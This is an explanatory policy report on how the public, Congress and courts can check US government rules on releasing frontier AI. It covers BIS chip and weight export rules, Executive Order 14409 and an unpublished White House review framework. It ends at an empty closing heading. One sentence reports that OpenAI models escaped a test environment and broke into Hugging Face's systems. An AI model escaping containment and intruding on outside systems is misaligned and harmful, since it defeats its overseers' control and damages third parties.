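# Public and legislative checks on government rules for releasing frontier AI

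## How rules on releasing AI models are made and who can check them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies build these models, and for most of the industry's short history they alone decided when to release them. Governments now take part in that decision, the United States government most of all. Here, "deployment rule" means any government decision, binding or nominally voluntary, on when, to whom or on what terms a company may release a frontier model or a customer may use one. Officials make most of these decisions inside the executive branch, often quickly and sometimes in private. Outsiders can learn of a decision, respond to it, delay it or change it through several channels. Which channels are open depends heavily on the legal form officials choose for the decision.

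Legislatures can pass statutes, as California and New York have done for frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Agencies can write rules under powers that a statute gives them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published a rule requiring licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most capable closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A president can also instruct agencies by executive order, as President Trump did on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order provides for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and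 a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before sharing it with other trusted partners. It also calls for guidance, official advice without the force of law, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities gain access to such models.

An order can also apply to a single firm. In June 2026 the administration used export-control powers to make the developer Anthropic suspend access to frontier AI with advanced cyber capabilities. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm, suggests that legislators examine the episode. The government can also ban a firm from procurement, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and so excluded it from defence work. Other agreements are voluntary. On 29 September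 2026 the heads of six companies signed an accord with the president on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Agency rules are the one kind of executive branch decision for which US law sets a general procedure that lets anyone object in advance and requires the agency to reply.

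### Notice and comment, step by step

Congress set out that procedure, which lawyers call notice and comment, in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It is now in section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. The agency begins by publishing a proposal in the Federal Register. The notice must identify the legal authority for the rule and either give its terms or describe the subjects involved. Since 2023 it has also had to link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. For rules with large economic effects, the agency must generally also give the White House's regulatory office an assessment of costs and benefits, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

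The agency then opens a docket, a public file usually on regulations.gov, and interested persons send in "written data, views, or arguments". Section 553 doesn't require commenters to be experts. It also sets no minimum length for the comment period, so an agency can keep it short.

After the comment period closes, the agency must consider the comments and publish a "concise general statement" of the final rule's basis and purpose. That wording does not require the agency to respond to comments. Judges, mostly in the lower courts, added that duty, as a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog points out. They hold that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores a significant comment, roughly one that would call for a change in the rule if the commenter is right.

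The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows that a court can suspend a rule because the agency did not adequately answer an objection raised in public comments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed one plan to cut ozone-forming emissions in 23 states. It chose the measures by finding the point beyond which more spending in upwind states would do little to clean the air downwind. Commenters asked whether that calculation would still hold if some states dropped out. Courts later blocked the step that brought states under the plan, and in the end the EPA could not apply it to 12 of the 23, which together accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions it had meant to address. In the final rule, the EPA replied only that the plan would continue for the remaining states. Five justices thought this sidestepped the question and suspended the rule against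 the challengers while their case went on. Four dissented. The commenters had not persuaded the EPA, but their objection was on the record, and the Court relied on it two years later. The case arose under the Clean Air Act, which has its own ban on "arbitrary" or "capricious" action, but the majority drew its test from general administrative law.

A final rule must normally be published at least 30 days before it takes effect. Under the Congressional Review Act, the wait is 60 days for a major rule, roughly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, and the agency must send every rule to Congress and to the head of GAO. Anyone the rule injures can then sue. According to *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'* (Claussen and Meyer, 2025), courts set aside the challenged agency action in 192 of 246 cases (78 percent) during the first Trump administration,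 mostly because the agency had skipped these procedures or reached arbitrary conclusions within them. That figure doesn't show how an ordinary rule would fare, since people sue over the rules they think they can beat. It does explain why an agency's lawyers might look for a way around section 553.

### The ways around it

Agencies often use one of several exceptions to the requirement that they propose a rule before issuing it. Between 2003 and 2010, they published about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without a prior proposal, according to audit figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025).

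Agencies most often avoid notice and comment by invoking "good cause". To do so, an agency must find, and explain in the rule, that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts construe this narrowly. They accept a threat to public health or safety, for example, but only if the agency has documented the threat in its record. They have also accepted good cause where advance notice would itself prompt harmful behaviour. An agency might argue this for AI, since a developer that learns of a coming restriction could release its model early. Invoking good cause can also remove the 60-day wait before major rules take effect. The Regulatory Flexibility Act, under which agencies study the burden on small businesses, does not apply either, because it covers only rules that began with a published proposal. Small AI companies lose more from this than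 large ones, which have other ways to reach the agency.

Agencies that skip the proposal stage often issue an interim final rule, which binds from publication and invites comments afterwards. *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024), a study on the website of the Administrative Conference of the United States, notes that the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide for such rules. GAO examined all 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. They asked for comments on 115 and received some on 109, in one case more than 120,000. But 64 of the 116, or 55 percent, never led to a later final rule, although the word "interim" implies that one will follow, and the final rule is where an agency would reply to comments. Agencies finalized the other 52 and documented their consideration of the comments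 for 49 of them, fewer than half of the 116.

That may overstate the neglect. Thirty of the 116 rules set terms for pandemic loans to small businesses, and an agency has little reason to finalise rules for a programme that has ended. Still, an older count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, cited by the Congressional Research Service, was worse. It found that agencies issued no superseding rule for 69 percent of interim final rules under President Obama and 82 percent in Trump's first term. Courts may also treat the lack of a first round of comments as harmless error if the agency takes comments later and issues a final version.

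Section 553 also does not apply at all to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". Here the agency need make no finding of urgency. Only three of the 116 rules in GAO's sample relied on this exemption, but officials have lately tried to widen it. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) published a determination that every federal effort to control the transfer of "goods, services, data, technology, and other items" across US borders counts as a foreign affairs function. Taken literally, that would include foreign access to an American AI model. Claussen and Meyer expect courts to reject the claim, because judges have always read the exemption narrowly and the Supreme Court has recently told them to defer less to agencies' readings of the law. They also see a practical use for it even if it fails in the end. A challenger who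 wants a rule frozen at once must show a good chance of winning, and a plausible exemption clouds that chance. In a field where a model can be out of date within months, the early freeze may be the only relief worth having. (Export controls have a broader exemption in a statute of their own.)

In 1973, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that studies procedure, proposed in Recommendation 73-5 to limit the military and foreign affairs exemption to matters that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret. Congress has kept the broader wording. The classified test in Executive Order 14409 might qualify even under the narrower version, but the terms on which a company may release a model seem less likely to.

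Section 553 exempts guidance from its public comment requirement because guidance is not binding, though a company that depends on an agency's goodwill may follow it anyway. Rules about an agency's own organisation are also exempt, as are matters relating to government contracts. An agency can therefore change what it is willing to buy without holding a comment period, even if a supplier loses a large part of its market.

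The last exception to review under the Administrative Procedure Act covers the president's own actions. It comes from *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, a 1992 Supreme Court case about the census. The Commerce Department had credited military personnel stationed overseas to their home states, which moved a seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington State, and a lower court found the choice arbitrary. The Supreme Court reversed because the president took the last step in the process and is not an "agency" under the Act, so there was no "final agency action" to review. Kovacs (2020), in *Constraining the Statutory President*, objects that this frees the president from notice, comment and review for arbitrariness even when he uses a power he holds only by statute. Presidents can still face claims that they have violated the Constitution or exceeded a statute, but those are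 harder to win than a claim that an agency failed to answer a public comment.

The president's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act is limited because a president almost always has to act through agencies, which the Act does bind, a point raised in H2O's law-school casebook *Franklin v. Massachusetts*. Judges disagree about how far the Act binds agencies that are carrying out a president's orders. When President Trump put a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, the Department of Homeland Security carried out his proclamation without notice and comment. In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the fee, partly for that reason, although another federal court had upheld it earlier, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). The earlier court had treated the agencies' steps as mere compliance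 with a lawful presidential act.

Executive Order 14409 also works through agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, where a challenger would face a different obstacle. Notice and comment applies to rules that bind the public, and the order is not to be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Officials who rely on a voluntary framework need no exemption from section 553, because its notice-and-comment requirement doesn't apply.

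### The other channels

Congress holds most of the remaining checks. In a hearing, a committee questions officials or executives in public. Any member may send an oversight letter, which is a written demand for information, but an agency may ignore it. A subpoena makes the demand a legal order, but it takes a committee vote or a chair with delegated power, so in practice the majority party controls it. Congress can also pass legislation that overrides the agency. It can use an appropriations law to bar the agency from spending money on a rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* describes. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can cancel a recent rule by a joint resolution of disapproval. Each of these three measures needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so they are hard to enact against the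 president's own decisions.

Courts can suspend or annul a decision, but only if someone with a concrete injury sues. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records. The agency must respond, but it may withhold classified material and trade secrets, which a file on the testing of a frontier model is likely to contain. Auditors, chiefly GAO and the inspectors general inside agencies, can examine how a programme works and publish what they find. Such audits can be slow and limited in scope. The study of interim final rules, which a Senate subcommittee requested, took from March 2025 to August 2026 and did not assess whether agencies had been right to cite good cause.

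A state can regulate the same companies through its own law, unless federal law overrides it (preemption). Federal officials can also challenge a state law in court. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department did this when it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Voters can replace the people who make these decisions, but only at elections, where AI is one issue among many.

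| Channel | Who may use it | Must the agency answer? | Can it stop the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a proposed rule | Anyone | Yes, if the comment is significant | Not alone, but a court may block a rule that ignores it |
| Hearing | Congressional committees | Only under subpoena | No |
| Oversight letter | Any legislator | No | No |
| Subpoena | Committees, in practice the majority | Yes, though enforcement can be slow | No |
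| Legislation or spending ban | Congress, with the president or over his veto | No, but it must obey | Yes |
| Disapproval resolution | Congress, with the president or over his veto | No, but it must obey | Yes, for recent rules only |
| Lawsuit | Anyone with a concrete injury | Yes, in court | Yes |
| Information request | Anyone | Yes, but it may withhold exempt records | No |
| Audit | GAO and inspectors general | It normally responds, but may reject the advice | No |
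| State law | State legislatures | No | No, but it can add duties for the same companies |
| Election | Voters | No | Only by replacing the people who decide |

### Three questions for any deployment rule

Formal legal powers are a poor guide to what happens in a given case, so it helps to ask the same questions of every deployment rule. One is whether outsiders could see the rule, since all the other channels work badly without a text. In early August 2026, the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies in the room knew the terms while the public did not.

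Officials who reply to outsiders as a courtesy can stop at any time, but a court can enforce a legal duty to reply. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

Whether anything changed as a result is the hardest of the three questions to settle. An agency may amend a rule after a wave of objections for unrelated reasons, such as a change of administration or a company's private lobbying. It may also drop a plan before publishing it because its lawyers foresee the objections, which leaves almost no evidence that the check worked.

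## Export rules on AI chips and model weights

Companies train and run frontier models on specialised chips, most of them American designs. A finished model is a set of weights that its owner can copy to a computer in another country. Controls on chips and weights therefore let the US government influence who can build frontier models and where companies can deploy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes these controls, issued three rules on frontier AI between September 2024 and November 2026. It asked for comments on all three, but only the first was still a proposal at the time.

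| Rule | Form | Comments due | In effect | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of large models | Proposed rule, 11 September 2024 | 11 October 2024 | Never | BIS did not finish it |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule, 15 January 2025 | 15 May 2025 | At once, though most duties were to begin on 15 May 2025 | BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it on 19 November 2026 |
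| Remote access to advanced chips | Interim final rule, 19 November 2026 | 19 January 2027 | At once, with 90 days' grace for existing data centres | In force |

### A proposal that BIS never finished

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the most powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did so once, through a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed to make the reports regular. Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to email BIS each quarter if it had carried out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). At the time, virtually no model in use had needed that many. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too. BIS would then have sent the company questions about its training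 plans, who held the weights, how it guarded them against theft, and what it had found when it tested the model for dangerous abilities. The company would have had 30 days to answer.

BIS gave the public 30 days to comment. It particularly wanted views on how often companies should report, how to store the sensitive material they submitted and where to set the thresholds. But it noted that the president's order set much of what companies would have to disclose, so BIS could do little about objections to the reporting requirement as a whole.

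The comments had no visible effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the proposal as unfinished that November. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and BIS never issued a final rule. Agencies have to respond to comments only when they finish a rule, so BIS never had to answer these. The election is enough to explain the outcome, since BIS had only about three months between the close of comments and the inauguration, which is little time to finish any rule. Objections may also have slowed BIS enough for it to miss the handover.

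### Why comment on export rules is a courtesy

The reporting proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. The other two rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One section of that law, 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS can issue an export rule without proposing it first and doesn't have to answer any comments it invites.

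The exemption also covers the part of the Administrative Procedure Act under which courts review agency decisions. If BIS failed to address a company's objection to an export rule, the company could not bring the kind of claim that led the Supreme Court to suspend the EPA's ozone plan. It could still try to argue that BIS had gone beyond its statute or violated the Constitution.

Supporters of the exemption have a reasonable case. If BIS took comments for 60 days before banning sales of a chip, buyers could use that time to stock up. Buyers of AI chips adapt quickly. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers of advanced American chips as BIS tightened controls on China. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in nearby data centres. Officials may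 also be relying on intelligence about smuggling that they can't put in a public docket or would rather not argue over in court.

The good-cause exception already covers most cases in which advance warning would do harm. The export statute goes further because BIS doesn't have to show that a warning would do harm in the case at hand. Some export rules clearly need surprise, but the AI Diffusion Rule did not, because it gave companies months to prepare.

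### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to most of the world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes how it sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 allied countries could buy unlimited chips, unless their parent company was from a less favoured country. BIS would normally refuse licences for exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country got a default quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

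The rule also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights are unpublished) trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company needed a licence or an exception to send such weights anywhere abroad, and BIS would presume against granting a licence except for a short list of allies.

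Comments were due on 15 May 2025, the day most of the duties were to begin, so BIS could not have read the last of them or changed the rule in response before companies had to comply. The four-month delay also weakens the argument that advance notice would have let buyers stock up, because they had until May to do so anyway. BIS could have published the same text as a proposal in January, taken comments for 60 days and still had a final rule by the middle of May. The timing suggests that BIS chose an interim final rule so that it would already be law when the next administration arrived, rather than a proposal that the new officials could decide whether to adopt.

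On 13 May, two days before the comment period closed, BIS announced that it was dropping the rule and had told its enforcement staff to ignore it. It did not publish a response to the comments. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) quotes the official reason, which was that the rule represented "ill-conceived and counterproductive" policies. The department later told GAO that dropping the rule would be good for the market.

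Chip companies had been saying much the same in public. Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it came out, although Anthropic supported it. So industry may well have given the new officials their reasons, but public sources don't show whether it did so in written comments or in private meetings. The dates do show that BIS had decided before the record was complete. Without the change of administration, the same objections would probably have produced amendments at most.

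On the same day, BIS issued guidance on other matters, again without a comment period. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS warned that anyone who used Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, risked breaking US export rules.

### Eighteen months in limbo

The department's press release could not repeal the Diffusion Rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat in the minority, asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule that the department should have sent to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. The department replied that it had only begun a process. GAO agreed about the planned repeal, but in May 2026 it decided that the refusal to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, because it applied to everyone, lifted duties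 that companies would otherwise have had, and was not provisional. By law, the refusal could not take effect until Congress had received it.

The export statute does not shield BIS's decisions from Congress, and a single senator without majority support established that by writing a letter. The process took six months, though, and GAO cannot make a department comply. There is also no sign that GAO's decision hastened the formal repeal. BIS had already sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory office on 26 February 2026, under an agenda entry in which it promised to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace it with something more streamlined. It withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

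Meanwhile, companies had to work out which rules still applied after the press release. A 2023 rule required a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies even outside China. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026, in new guidance, that this requirement had stayed in force throughout, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). If there had been a comment period, somebody would very likely have raised the question in the first week.

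### The rule on remote access

The replacement came out on 15 November 2026 and took effect four days later. It covers rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H100 chips) to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence under its exception for small orders.

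The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer, that change of use needs a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need one too, unless the recipient is American-owned.

The same document repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model weights, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out. No company had ever had to comply with the weights control. (By then the administration had used export powers on a developer directly, in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.)

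Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department relied on the 2018 statute to skip prior notice and comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so it is too early to judge their effect. The timetable is slightly more lenient than the Diffusion Rule's. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have until about 17 February to get a licence, which gives BIS about four weeks after comments close to change the rule to help them. Suppliers making new shipments had no grace period.

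BIS may not be the right body to persuade. Its announcement, BIS (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue this one. The officials who read public comments may agree with them but be unable to change the text.

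There is plenty for them to write about. Within days of the release, lawyers had found problems that a draft would have exposed before anyone had to obey it:

- The rule exempts computing power used only for recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. Its introduction says that operators serving such systems need a licence after 90 days. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises clients to check that the exemption exists before relying on it.
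- Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies must get a licence to continue, but the rule does not define "significant". WilmerHale infers that it means the 12 million threshold.
- BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service was outside its rules. It now says that the 2023 requirement already applied where a restricted company bought the capacity or was its main user, and it encourages companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review calls this retroactive.
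- BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it had that power. Congress has not passed the bill.

Only the last of these would give a company much basis for a lawsuit, because the exemption bars companies from claiming that BIS acted arbitrarily. BIS may still correct the others. Until it does, operators have to guess, and a wrong guess could be a violation.

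Comments didn't prompt the rule either. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier. Johnson describes reports about Huang's relationship with an associate at Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and about billions of dollars in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Some of the chips may have ended up in China. The scandal could explain the rule's timing, and perhaps which side won the argument inside the government, but it can't explain most of the rule's content. Officials do not write 132 pages of export regulation in a few days, and lawyers had long expected a similar rule.

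### Is a late comment as good as an early one?

BIS's defenders could reply that the agency accepts comments after a rule appears, and that a comment is worth the same whenever it arrives. The agency's earlier chip rules give this some support. In October 2022 BIS imposed its main controls on chips for China through interim rules, and a year later it revised them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, accepted in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) that the revision responded to public comments. Those comments helped BIS make the rules both more workable and stricter. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS clarified some exemptions and gave American and allied suppliers more flexibility, but it also extended the controls to more chips, more machinery and more countries.

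In January 2025, BIS again acted on "requests from the public", according to the opening of its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The requests were for procedures that would help chip factories, and the firms that assemble and test chips, show that they were following the rules. They presumably came from people who know a great deal about chip factories. The Semiconductor Industry Association submitted another set of comments that March, *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025).

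The evidence from across the government is less encouraging. In 2012 GAO examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. The agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, but by mid-2012 they had not followed up or replied on 26, about a third. One of the 26, which defined a "pre-existing condition" for President Obama's health care law, drew 4,627 comments and no published response.

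GAO found that when agencies did respond to late comments, they often improved the rule. Late comments surely helped some rules, but an agency is more likely to reopen a rule it already wants to change, so the rules with replies aren't a fair sample of what a late comment can do. GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to respond. The budget office doubted that guidance would help much, and the recommendation is still open.

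Agencies invited comments on 63 percent of the major rules in the 2012 study and on all but one of the 116 in GAO's 2026 audit, but it isn't clear that they have become better at responding. In the 2026 audit, 64 rules never led to a final rule, which is where agencies normally answer comments. Even if all 30 pandemic loan rules in the audit were among those 64, 34 of the other 86 rules, or 40 percent, had no final rule. The two studies measured slightly different things, so this doesn't show that agencies have become worse at responding. GAO also counted only final rules, and an agency can respond in a second interim rule, as BIS did in 2023.

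Neither study compared similar rules with early and late comment periods, as a proper test would. Still, an agency that has already issued a rule has less reason to listen, because its officials have defended the text in public and companies have spent money complying with it. BIS also can't be sued for wrongly skipping the proposal, as most of the agencies GAO studied could be. Whether it revises a rule therefore depends on its own inclination and on whether the people asking have something it needs. Chipmakers do, because BIS relies on them to understand the technology and to check their customers. A small data centre in Johor, or a member of the public worried about the spread of powerful models, seems to have little to offer in exchange.

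BIS can take back even the gains chipmakers have made. The remote-access rule of November 2026 narrowed the ways factories can show that a customer's chip falls outside the controls, and BIS did not consult them beforehand.

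## The White House's unpublished review framework and its accord with six companies

In Executive Order 14409, which is public, President Trump told officials to set up a scheme for examining frontier models before release. Officials then wrote a seven-page framework for the reviews, which the White House has kept secret, so hardly anyone can check it for mistakes. By contrast, lawyers could start finding mistakes in BIS's export rules within days because BIS published the text.

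### What the order says

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to produce two things, one of which was the classified cyber test and its threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the government's civilian cyber defence agency, but doesn't need a request from the developer. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so no company has a right to know why its model qualified.

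The other was the voluntary framework for giving the government access to a model for up to 30 days. A developer can first ask whether a model it is building is covered. After the government, "trusted partners" get early access so that they can strengthen their defences. These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the company and the government choose together. The 30 days are counted back from the partners' access, not from public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, or cover what happens if the government wants more time.

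The section ends with the clause disclaiming any licensing power. Just Security, a national security law site, argues that the president could not have created a licensing system by this order anyway, because he would have needed a statute. The clause limits only section 3 and does not affect the powers officials hold under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to take two models offline.

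### From 90 days to 30

A draft from May would have given the government 90 days. The president was to sign it in the Oval Office with invited technology executives present, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) attributes the cancellation to reported phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders. The most prominent public objection to the draft was that it would slow American developers in their race with China. Some critics also feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

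Twelve days later the president signed a version with the 30-day window. The draft had already included the disclaimer about licensing. The reports link Sacks and the other callers to the cancelled ceremony, but only the timing suggests that they also got the window shortened. Still, a central term of the policy was cut by two-thirds in under two weeks, and people who couldn't call the president had no docket for submitting comments.

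OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order, partly, Tillipman thinks, because the framework didn't exist yet and they expected to help write it. They also want to sell to the government. An agency could require bidders to have taken part in the reviews, or score them higher for doing so. Something similar happened with cloud computing. The budget office issued guidance on how agencies should check the security of cloud services, the checks became a practical condition of selling to the government, and Congress eventually wrote the programme into law. Contracts are exempt from notice and comment, so agencies could take the early steps with AI reviews without asking for public comment.

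While that was a forecast, others argued that developers were already being compelled. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto licensing regime and cited the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* judged the finished framework voluntary "in name only". Both episodes happened in June, before the framework was finished, so they can't show that it compels anyone, but they do give developers reason to worry about what officials might do if they decline a review.

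### Read in the room, then withheld

The White House met its deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already given feedback on a draft.

The next day officials went through the text with a wider group at the White House. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among the attendees. Officials did not let them photograph or scan the text. So even the companies that agreed to the framework were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September.

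Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and says that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reported that officials said at the meeting that they might extend the framework to open models later.

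During the 30 days, a model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model makes the review more realistic but leaves the developer little time to fix any problems it finds.

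In September, people familiar with the framework still had basic questions, such as how a company should approach the government, who would examine its model and which models the framework covered. One of them summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. Such an incident occurred in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

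The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an older source of information, also stopped publishing its findings. The centre has tested models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. By May 2026 it had added Google, Microsoft and xAI and completed more than 40 assessments. A week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that it was still not publishing. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders had little basis for complaint because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the centre's early agreements with developers never provided for public transparency.

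### Is there a good reason for the secrecy?

In August, the White House offered little explanation for not publishing the framework. The official who spoke to Axios said only that the White House doesn't "broadcast" every unclassified document. Others have made a better case for keeping the framework unpublished.

A developer that knew the test questions and scoring could train a model to score just under the threshold. Tillipman, who dislikes the framework, concedes that developers would game a published test almost at once. A published test could also teach attackers new methods. A columnist in Semafor's *View* thinks the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which any government would want to keep to itself. He also doubts that there is much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

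Officials who publish a definition in August may also find it out of date by November, and may feel they have to defend it anyway. Finally, people usually object to secret law because it allows punishment for breaking rules no one could read. That objection is much weaker if companies are free not to take part.

The arguments about gaming and attackers are convincing for the test, but they don't apply to the framework. The order classified the test and the threshold, but not the framework. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that some details must stay secret but sees no excuse for hiding the definition of a covered model or the general criteria for judging it.

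Export controls show how officials could publish the criteria for review while keeping the tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the government has published technical thresholds for encryption and computer hardware for decades while keeping its own assessments classified. BIS did the same with the threshold of 10^26 operations in the Diffusion Rule. De Mooy wants a similar public threshold for the reviews, so that a developer can predict before it finishes training whether its model will be reviewed. She admits that computing power alone would be a crude measure, because developers can make a model much more capable through inexpensive work after the main training run, but it could still help officials decide which models to examine. She also proposes that a developer should be free to release its model when the review period runs out,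 unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal, and officials would publish yearly figures on how many models they had reviewed and with what outcome, without revealing any test questions.

The other two arguments are weaker. BIS revises its published chip thresholds as hardware improves, and the NSA could revise a published screen too. Voluntary participation justifies secrecy only as long as companies lose nothing by staying out. If agencies start to favour participants when they award contracts, companies will lose business under criteria they can't read.

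The critics have different objections. Londoño mainly objects that a secret evaluation defeats its purpose of reassuring the public. People will suspect that a company passed because it had friends in the White House, or failed because it had none. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry still doesn't know the thresholds or who is on the list of trusted partners, so smaller developers that weren't invited can't plan for a review or try to get onto the list. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have early access and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. A bank on the list could be patching its systems weeks before a rival has seen the model.

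### Three letters and a lawsuit

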